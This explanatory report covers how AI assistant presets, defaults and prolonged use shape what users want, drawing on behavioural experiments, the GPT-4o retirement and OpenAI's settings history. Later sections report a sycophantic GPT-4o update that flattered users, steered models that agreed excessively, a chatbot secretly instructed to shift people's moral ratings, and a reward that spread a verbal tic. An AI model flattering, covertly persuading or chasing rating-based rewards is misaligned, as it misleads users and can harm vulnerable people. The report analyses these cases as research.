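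### Defaults on a real car

Donkers and colleagues also ran a 49-week field study on the website of a premium car manufacturer, where customers configured cars costing about €58,000 on average. Customers who agreed to try a test version of the site got one of four sets of defaults at random. The researchers compared the resulting 1,123 cars with 7,485 from the ordinary site, which had no defaults.

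| Set of defaults | Change in price of parts with a default | Change in price of other parts | Change in price of the whole car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most basic) | +€260 | −€286 | −€25 |
| 2 | +€627 | +€394 | +€1,021 |
| 3 | +€936 | −€679 | +€256 |
| 4 (most luxurious) | +€1,202 | −€640 | +€561 |

The most luxurious defaults raised spending the most on the parts they applied to, but customers then spent less on the rest of the car, and the second set earned the manufacturer more overall. Customers who volunteer for a test version may differ from those who don't, so comparisons among the four sets are more reliable than those with the ordinary site. The changes of −€286 and +€394 could also be due to chance.

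To separate the effects of individual choices, the researchers fitted a model in which each customer has a number α, which is higher the more she is drawn to expensive options. After each choice, α becomes α + β*P*, where *P* is the price of the option she chose, rescaled so that the cheapest option for that part is −1 and the most expensive is +1. If β is positive, choosing an expensive option makes her more drawn to expensive options afterward, and choosing a cheap one makes her less so, as preference updating predicts. If β is negative, the effect is reversed, as with balancing.

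For choices made without a default, β was 0.083. It was −0.224 for accepted defaults and −0.033 for rejected ones, though the last figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Donkers and colleagues conclude that accepting a default suppressed preference updating but not balancing, which probably continued because the site always displayed the running total. They attribute the weak carry-over from rejected defaults to customers still taking the default as a recommendation.

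The same model allows a rough comparison between the immediate effect of a default and the effect of an active choice on later choices. Making an option the default multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.8 (*e* to the power 1.023). Actively choosing the most expensive version of one part multiplied the odds of choosing the most expensive version of the next part over the cheapest by only about 1.2, ignoring a scaling factor that varies between parts. But these effects accumulate in the model, so five such choices in a row would multiply the odds by about 2.3.

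A default may therefore change more people's initial choices, while an active choice has more influence on later ones. A company that preselected More would probably have more users on that setting than a company that made everyone choose. But the second company's users might be more likely to conclude that they like warmth and to look for it in the next assistant they try. Because tone settings are free, users would have less reason to balance one choice against another, so accepting a default might have no later effect instead of a negative one. The later choices in these studies were all part of the same purchase, so the studies don't show whether the effect would last until the user tried another assistant.

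### An arbitrary first answer

An early answer can influence later ones even if it was based on something irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. More than 95% of students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their prices were consistent with one another even though an arbitrary number had influenced them.

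Ariely and colleagues give the example of a student who has no exact price in mind for an average wine, only a range from $5 to $30. If she is asked whether she would pay $25, she could reasonably say yes or no. Once she says yes, she has to value a better wine at more than $25. Someone who saw only her later answers might think she had known all along what each wine was worth to her.

In another experiment, 44 students listened to three similarly unpleasant noises. After each one, the researchers asked whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, and then asked for the smallest payment they would accept. The sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students, and the reverse for others. The first sum had more influence than the latest. After the third noise, when everyone had considered all three sums, students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those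 who had started at 10 cents asked for 45.

The arbitrary number affected prices without clearly affecting how unpleasant people found the noise. When 90 students ranked a noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, its rank did not depend on the digits that had influenced their prices. A user who happens to set warmth to 8 out of 10 might likewise keep choosing numbers near 8 without liking warm replies any more than before. The effect also extends beyond money. People first asked about three minutes of noise were later willing to hear 162 seconds of it to avoid an unpleasant drink, compared with 82 seconds for people first asked about one minute.

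Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) gave 78 students random numbers from a computer and found correlations close to zero between those numbers and what the students would pay, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Another team repeated one of the noise experiments and reported that it failed to replicate. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) pointed out that this result was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. Nearly half of the prices in that replication were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to reduce them.

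In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) found the anchoring effect in three new experiments. Across 30 items pooled from several studies, the average correlation was 0.27. The effect was stronger when the random numbers covered prices that people might plausibly pay. In the failed replication by Fudenberg and colleagues, many of the numbers were far above what students would pay for a planner or a box of chocolates. This can't fully explain the failure, because the original experiment had almost the same problem and produced the largest effect.

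The replications matter more now because of doubts about other work by Ariely. In September 2026 a journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that he co-wrote, after Simonsohn and his colleagues found signs of data tampering. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that it was his second retraction and that he said he was not sure how the problem arose. Neither retraction concerns the 2003 experiments. Simonsohn and colleagues tested those experiments in 2013 and found that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the results, but such a test assumes that the data are genuine. The independent studies are therefore better evidence, and they support a smaller effect than the original experiments did.

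*Anchoring in economics*, a broader meta-analysis by Maniadis and colleagues, pooled 53 studies of prices and also found a moderate anchoring effect, with non-random numbers having more influence than random ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports weaker or no effects for random numbers. A slider's starting point is rarely random, since a company has chosen it, so it may influence users more than the digits of a social security number would.

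*Default pull* argues that a default could work in a similar way, by prompting people to consider whether they prefer it. Someone who starts at level 8 on a warmth slider might think of reasons to like warmth and settle on 7, when she would otherwise have picked 5. If she then uses 7 as her usual level in other apps, the first company's default has influenced settings that the company doesn't control.

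### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have studied how making a choice changes later preferences since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate the products again. The women tended to rate the chosen product higher the second time and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uneasy about giving up the good points of what they rejected and reduce that unease by deciding that their choice was better than they had thought.

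M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that this design, known as the free-choice paradigm, can produce the same result when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose every user rates two presets, Friendly and Efficient, at 6 out of 10, but the ratings are imprecise. Half of the users really like Friendly at 7 and Efficient at 5, and for the other half it is the reverse. Everyone chooses the preset they like more. If the second ratings are accurate, the chosen preset averages 7 and the rejected one 5. This new two-point gap reflects preferences the users already had before they chose.

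The same problem can arise when researchers infer preferences from a series of purchases. Donkers and colleagues simulated customers for whom β was 0.083 after a choice without a default. A model that ignored differences in the customers' initial tastes estimated β at 0.277, more than three times the true value. In that model, a customer who has always liked luxury and buys one expensive part after another appears to have a growing taste for it. A version that allowed for initial differences recovered the correct figure.

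One solution is to add a group that rates the items twice before choosing. In the example, this group would also show a two-point gap between the preset they later chose and the other. If people who choose between the two ratings show a three-point gap, choosing accounts for the extra point. When Chen and Risen had people rate items twice before choosing, they found a gap that choosing could not have caused, so much of the older evidence is hard to interpret.

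Another solution is to make sure that existing preferences can't guide the choice. Tali Sharot and colleagues, also in 2010, had people choose between vacation destinations that they believed were hidden in very brief displays. The displays actually contained nonsense, so the choice was blind. People still rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had made the choice for them. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled free-choice experiments that corrected for the statistical problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Chen and Risen's objection means that the classic design can't prove the effect, but the effect itself seems to be real.

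### Remembering a choice one never made

If people learn their preferences from their choices, a mistaken belief about what they chose should change what they want. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something they didn't pick. In a 2014 study they asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants missed most of the swaps. When they chose between the same pairs again, they were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the researchers had presented it as their choice. They also rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them individually.

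Existing preferences can't easily explain this result, because people moved towards the face they had liked less. People who miss a swap may have had little preference between the two faces, so the fairest test includes everyone who experienced a swap, whether or not they noticed it.

Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a longer-lasting change in 2018, this time in political attitudes. They secretly altered some of participants' survey answers and asked them to confirm the altered answers. A week later, participants' attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had also given arguments for them. Explaining a choice may therefore strengthen its effect, even if the person never made it.

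A similar mistake could happen with an AI assistant. A programmer who mistypes the name of a Claude Code style may believe she is using Concise when she still has the default. An assistant might also remark that a user prefers blunt feedback when she had only accepted a setting. If she believes the remark, she may start asking for blunt feedback elsewhere. None of the experiments described here showed this with an assistant, and people may care less about a tone setting than about a political opinion.

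### Testing the effect with AI presets

An experiment on AI presets would have to separate the effect of choosing a style from the effects of already liking it and getting used to it. Researchers could show some new users two unlabelled cards and ask them to pick one. The app would then randomly tell each user that they had chosen either Warm or Brisk. It would tell other new users that it had assigned them one of the two styles. Before using the assistant, both groups would choose between pairs of unlabelled replies that gave the same advice, one in a warmer tone and the other in a brisker tone.

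In a hypothetical experiment, 60% of users who believe they chose Warm prefer the warmer replies, compared with 48% of those who believe they chose Brisk. Among users who were assigned a style, 55% of the Warm group and 51% of the Brisk group prefer the warmer replies. The style's name therefore accounts for 4 percentage points of the difference, and believing they chose it adds another 8. A researcher who looked only at the first two groups would attribute all 12 points to choosing.

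A blind pick differs from an ordinary menu choice, so the experiment would also need three more groups. One would have to choose between Warm and Brisk, another would start with Warm preselected, and the third would choose between the replies before seeing any menu. The researcher should compare whole groups, including people who rejected the default. Comparing only people who ended up with Warm would bring back Chen and Risen's problem, because people who pick Warm unprompted probably liked warmth more to begin with.

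To find out whether the preference lasts, the researcher could give everyone the same neutral assistant for a week, then repeat the test with new replies and an unfamiliar menu. The group that had to choose might differ from the group without a menu by more than the default group does. If so, the carry-over that Donkers and colleagues found within a single purchase would also apply to AI presets and last at least a week.

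## How using an AI changes what people want from it

A user who sets ChatGPT's warmth to More and leaves it there may read hundreds of warm replies in the next month. Reading them could change what she wants from an AI, apart from any effect of choosing the setting. The closest experiments varied whether people talked to an AI or a person, how friendly an AI was, or which search engine people used, but none varied a settings menu.

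Suppose by the end of the month she wants warm replies from any assistant she tries. She may have learned that warmth helps her, perhaps because she takes criticism better when it is kind. Choosing warmth may have become a habit, because she no longer thinks about the setting or because she is used to working with that style. She may have become attached to the assistant and expect to miss it. Or her standards may have changed, so a reply she once found normal now seems curt.

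These four explanations predict different things. If she has learned something, her beliefs about warm replies should have changed, and the beliefs of someone who already knew such replies well should change less. If she has merely stopped thinking about the setting, asking her to choose again should break the habit. If she is attached, she should be sad to lose this assistant even when another is equally warm. If her standards have changed, she should rate the same reply differently than she did a month earlier.

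### Talking to an AI instead of a person

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned each person to one or the other at random, told them which, and had them talk by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, with the same instructions to be supportive as the human listeners. The combined results cover 944 people, about two thirds of whom had said they preferred the AI.

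People who had chosen the AI and got it were the most satisfied. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who had chosen the AI but got a person. Among those who had chosen a person, getting the AI instead raised satisfaction by 0.52 points and made no clear difference to enjoyment, perceived empathy or the desire to continue.

This difference probably came from people's tastes and expectations. People who chose the AI already thought it less judgmental than a person and better at giving advice, and a language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it. The researchers randomly assigned people's partners, but not their choices, so the result doesn't show that choosing the AI made the conversation better.

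Shi and colleagues then asked people whether they would choose an AI or a person next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person, so the odds of choosing an AI were about 2.8 times as high in the first group. People who had originally wanted a person were also more likely to choose an AI next time if they had just talked to one.

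However, most of this gap seems to come from the people who talked to a person. Among those who talked to the AI, 68% had chosen an AI beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from 62% to 45.5%. These comparisons are rough, because the second question referred to a "human stranger" instead of another participant, and no group answered both questions without a conversation in between. But they suggest that talking to either kind of partner can make people more likely to choose that kind.

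People's beliefs changed in a way that fits learning. After talking to the AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected (*d* = 0.91). Those who had wanted a person rated the AI's support as highly as people who chose the AI had expected to rate it. People who talked to a person found their listener no more supportive than expected, but 1.23 points less judgmental. Expecting to be judged was one of the strongest predictors of avoiding a human partner, so finding less judgment than expected may be why talking to a stranger made people more willing to talk to a person again, even though the stranger wrote only 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57.

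### A month of daily conversations

People in those experiments made their second choice minutes after the conversation. Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned some to discuss personal topics and others to discuss non-personal ones, and let a third group talk about anything. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a person.

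| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | Would choose AI: after | Would choose a person: before | Would choose a person: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both changes were small (*d* = 0.12), and most people still wanted to talk to a person.

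In their summary, the researchers write that preferences shifted only when conversations became personal. But the group that could talk about anything changed almost as much as the personal group. Only about 10% of its conversations were mainly for emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Either a few such conversations are enough to shift preferences, or people also became more willing to confide in ChatGPT after finding it useful for other things. The second explanation fits less well with the results for the non-personal group, which used ChatGPT just as regularly and did not change.

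The non-personal group's results are also evidence against the simplest explanation based on habit. If people had come to prefer AI just because they opened ChatGPT every day, all three groups should have shifted. A narrower habit of telling ChatGPT about one's problems would still fit the results, as would learning or attachment.

People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. The validation may have led them to choose AI, which would matter for a warmth setting. But people who were already starting to like the AI may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the amount of validation themselves.

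The overall rise may be overstated, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained. The researchers excluded participants who hardly used the chatbot, and some of those may have disliked it. The comparison between topics is more reliable, though the groups differed somewhat before they started. After adjusting for this, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. The final survey came on the last day, so it can't show whether the preference lasted after the daily conversations ended.

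### Learning about an option or forgetting to switch back

A field experiment with search engines separates what people learn by using a product from their failure to change a setting. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, almost all of them with Google. With participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers 1,461 people. The table compares three randomly assigned groups of Google users, including those who turned down the researchers' offer.

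| What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches, weeks later |
|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a search engine and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Paid people to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Paid people to use Bing for two days, then left the setting alone | 40% |

When Google users were simply asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing, so they were not staying with Google just because switching was a nuisance. Many more picked Bing when they had used it for two weeks before choosing. Among those who switched for a $10 payment, 33% stayed with Bing when the payment ended.

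The third group never had to choose again, and Bing kept an even larger share of its searches. Some people had apparently just left the setting alone. When Allcott and colleagues asked the group why they still used Bing, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. The 18-point difference from the second group doesn't measure only inattention, though, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one.

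Even people who deliberately keep a product may do so because it is good or because they are used to it. Of those who chose to stay with Bing after two weeks, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. They could give both answers, so the survey can't separate the two reasons.

The few participants who normally used Bing chose Google for about the same share of their searches whether or not they had first used it for two weeks (16% and 18%). If two weeks were enough to form a habit, Google should have gained from the trial as Bing did. Most Bing users probably knew Google already and had little to learn. Each group had only about 30 people, so this evidence for learning is only suggestive.

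The other result points towards habit. The extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page for half of the Google users offered $10. Google users' ratings of Bing's overall quality relative to Google rose by 0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2 with the normal order, but by only 0.16 with the reversed order. Yet Bing's share of searches fell by just 3.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. If people stayed mainly because they had discovered that Bing's results were good, bad results should have driven more of them away. But the estimate is imprecise, and Allcott and colleagues can't rule out a fall of up to 9 points.

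The search experiment also supports letting people try an option before they choose. In a simulation based on their results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who prefer Google would stay on Bing. If everyone were then asked to choose, users would be about as well off as before, and Google's share would still fall by 15 points. An AI company could likewise put everyone on a warmer default for a month and then ask them to choose.

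### Liking and wanting at five levels of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the effect of a slider's level in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used activation steering to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1), with the ordinary model at 0. The relationship-seeking versions were warmer and more humorous, talked about their supposed feelings and experiences, and showed more interest in the user.

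The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics and half politics. In a second, similar experiment, 1,506 people had only one conversation each. Participants couldn't choose or change their version, so the experiments test the effect of using a version, not of choosing it.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people would keep wanting an AI while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. To measure liking, they asked people after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, this gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings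 of the colder ones had risen.

To measure wanting, they asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the friendlier versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

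So liking and wanting diverged, but not by much. The average participant still found the friendlier versions more engaging at the end. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked their AI less over time but became sadder to stop using it, while 45% increased on both measures. The friendlier versions increased the share of people in the first group by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. These groups depend only on whether each person's ratings tended to rise or fall, so they include people who hardly changed.

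Attachment fits these results better than the idea that people learned friendly AI is superior, since people can miss something that they no longer find as enjoyable or useful. People found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the colder ones, and felt less understood as the month went on, especially with the friendlier versions. Using those versions for a month also made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

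The behavioural evidence for attachment is weaker. At the end, participants could leave at once or stay without extra pay to say goodbye to their AI. Of those who had talked to one for a month, 44% said goodbye, but people with relationship-seeking versions were not clearly more likely to do so than people with colder ones. Saying goodbye was most common at +0.5, but also fairly common at −1, where some people felt worse afterwards.

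The +0.5 version also scored highest for engagement, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship. The friendliest version, +1, scored lower on all of these. On a slider with these five levels, the second-highest would therefore be the most likely to make people attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 before users changed any settings.

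ChatGPT's Warmth control probably changes much less than this steering did. Steering towards friendliness also made the model more likely to agree with users and flatter them, so some of the effects may have come from agreement rather than warmth. In ordinary use, someone who tired of a gushing assistant could also turn the warmth down. An experiment that let people adjust the warmth would show whether they turned it down or turned it up to recover the initial pleasure.

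In the second experiment, a month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were not clearly more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a colder one. The two studies compared different things, but this result is a reason for caution about the five-minute conversations that Shi and colleagues tested, because an immediate change in what people say they would choose may not last without further use.

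### Judging the same thing differently

The falling ratings of the friendlier versions could also reflect a change in standards. The strength of the steering stayed the same all month, but people may have come to take friendliness for granted and judge the AI on other things. Alternatively, the novelty may have worn off, or people with the colder versions may have learned to get more out of them. Each person used only one version, so the results don't show whether using a friendly version for a month makes a cooler one seem colder.

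Researchers could test this by having everyone rate the same set of replies, ranging from cool to warm, before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues asked participants at the start how warm and sociable an ideal assistant should be, and researchers could ask this again at the end. If people assigned to a friendly version then wanted a warmer, more sociable assistant than people assigned to a cold version did, their ideals would have moved towards what they had been using.

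Participants in the study placed their AI on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". The relationship-seeking versions scored about 14 points closer to "friend", one of the largest effects in the study. This might change the standards users apply to an AI, because people expect different things of friends and tools. Someone who thinks of her assistant as a friend may be hurt by a short answer that she would welcome from a search engine.

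In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people judge the same acts more than once. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

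Two weeks later, 47 people returned. For cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 right after it, and was now 6.81. Ratings of the control cases fell by 0.2 points over the same two weeks, about half a point less. The shift towards strictness was larger, from 3.19 to 4.67, but only 26 people had given ratings low enough to be included. The further change after the conversation was not clear enough in either case to show that the effect grew.

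The arguments always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an act an 8 one day might give it a 7 on another day without talking to anyone, which could look like persuasion. The control cases don't fully rule out this explanation because their ratings were more moderate on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but a better control would be cases with equally extreme ratings that people discussed with the neutral chatbot.

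Even if the effect is real, it may not generalize, because the participants were few, young and from one university, and the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A warmer tone doesn't make an assistant argue for anything, so the study is more relevant to settings that affect how readily the assistant challenges users, which could change the arguments they hear. The study also measured judgments of particular cases, and a person can become more lenient about one manager's favoritism while still thinking that fairness matters as much as ever.

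### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, the model in the 28-day study, later became the best-known example of people wanting to keep an AI they were used to. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some people were trying to recreate it themselves, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

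Two papers analyze what the protesters wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses a language model to classify a much larger collection of posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two reasons.

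These percentages describe the protest, not ChatGPT users in general. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's collection averaged about ten posts each. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. Posts written to win back a model may also exaggerate how much their writers miss it.

OpenAI's usage figures have the opposite problem. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could use the model selector, so everyone else might have preferred GPT-4o without being able to show it. Wu also describes how ChatGPT could switch users who had selected GPT-4o to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. The people who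 most valued GPT-4o for emotional support may therefore have had the most reason to stop choosing it.

Any of the four explanations could account for some of the protest. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had learned its strengths and how to use them. Others may have found GPT-5 cold because GPT-4o had set their standard for warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research into companion apps to interpret the reaction as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgment that the new model was less capable.

 

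Some of the anger was about losing a choice. One user told OpenAI, in a post that Lai quotes, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." People can resent losing an option, and want it more as a result, even if they weren't especially attached to it before.

A blind comparison would help separate attachment to GPT-4o from a preference for its style. Researchers could show former users pairs of unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and its successor, then other pairs with labels. People who chose GPT-4o's replies in both cases would prefer how it writes, while those who chose them only when they saw the name would be showing loyalty to the model or an expectation that its replies were better.

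OpenAI says complaints from GPT-4o's users shaped the later personality options, including the Friendly style and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Choosing Friendly and setting both controls to More might satisfy someone who missed only GPT-4o's manner, but someone attached to GPT-4o itself would probably see the result as an imitation.

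## How settings feed back into the product

When users pick a preset, move a slider or rate a reply, they give the company information it can use to redesign the assistant. The company may revise the menu, the default or the model's training, and people make their next choices on the revised version. Choices made in the menu can therefore affect users who never open it, through changes to the default or the training.

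ChatGPT's presets began in August 2025 with four options, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a longer list, in which Robot became Efficient and Listener became Friendly. The company said the new list reflected what it had learned about "how people naturally steer the model". But OpenAI had already chosen the model's tone and the menu of presets, so what it learned partly reflected its own earlier decisions.

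OpenAI has changed its models' default tone in response to complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI had GPT-5 use phrases like "good question" more often after users called it cold. GPT-5.1 was warmer still. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a more conversational default personality in January 2026 and a more "measured and grounded" tone in February.

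Users' choices can also become training data. The router that decided when GPT-5 should reason for longer learned partly from when users switched models by hand. If many people switched to the reasoning model for tax questions, the router could learn to send other people's tax questions there too.

### The Nerdy preset and the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a preset that few people used changed the replies that everyone received. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin", mostly in metaphors, had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

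The words became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI traced many of them to users who had selected Nerdy. The preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it ((0.667/0.025)/(0.333/0.975)).

The preset's system prompt was partly responsible, since it instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared replies to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

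OpenAI had applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. But as the words became more common in those replies during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt. The words had started out much rarer without the prompt, so the increase there added far fewer mentions of goblins.

OpenAI attributes the goblin mentions to a feedback loop in training. Training rewards playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's replies as examples for further training, which strengthens the habit. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

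OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, dropped the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by then, never offered the Nerdy preset but used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins" and allowed mentions only where clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

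The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training, although something else in the training could have made the words more common in both kinds of reply. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would test this directly.

Users' choices seem to have played little part. OpenAI based the reward on its own idea of a nerdy style, and nothing in its account suggests that the preset's popularity mattered, so the goblins might have spread just as far if nobody had selected Nerdy. A company can therefore change its whole product by adding an option, before it learns anything from who picks it. Testing the option alone may not reveal the wider change. OpenAI had checked its original presets for flattery, but that check would not have caught frequent mentions of goblins.

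### Ratings and the sycophantic update

Users' ratings had a more direct effect in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users usually give a thumbs-down when something is wrong, but they sometimes favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of users may also have worsened sycophancy in some cases.

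A small change in how much users' ratings count can reverse which reply the training favors. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 7 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid reply wins by 6.8 to 6.3. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.4. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out general conditions under which preference data skews a reward and changes a model's behavior.

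OpenAI also relied on users' reactions when it decided to release the update. It gave candidate versions to small groups of users and compared ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on them.

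After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users complained that ChatGPT praised them too much. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. These complaints don't necessarily contradict the test. The people who complained may have been a minority, or users may prefer a compliment in a single comparison but find it irritating after a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, supports the second explanation, because it says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

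The withdrawal did not completely solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though we can't tell from these cases how many of the crises its flattery caused.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalization. It argued that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose from several default personalities and look for more democratic ways to gather feedback on the defaults. It released the first four personalities that August.

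Personalization helps when people like different tones, but it is a poor remedy for users' tendency to reward agreement, because each user can choose the version that agrees with them most. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo acknowledges this danger, writing that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, though that would clearly be a bad idea. Users' menu choices also give the company more data, which may have the same bias as their ratings.

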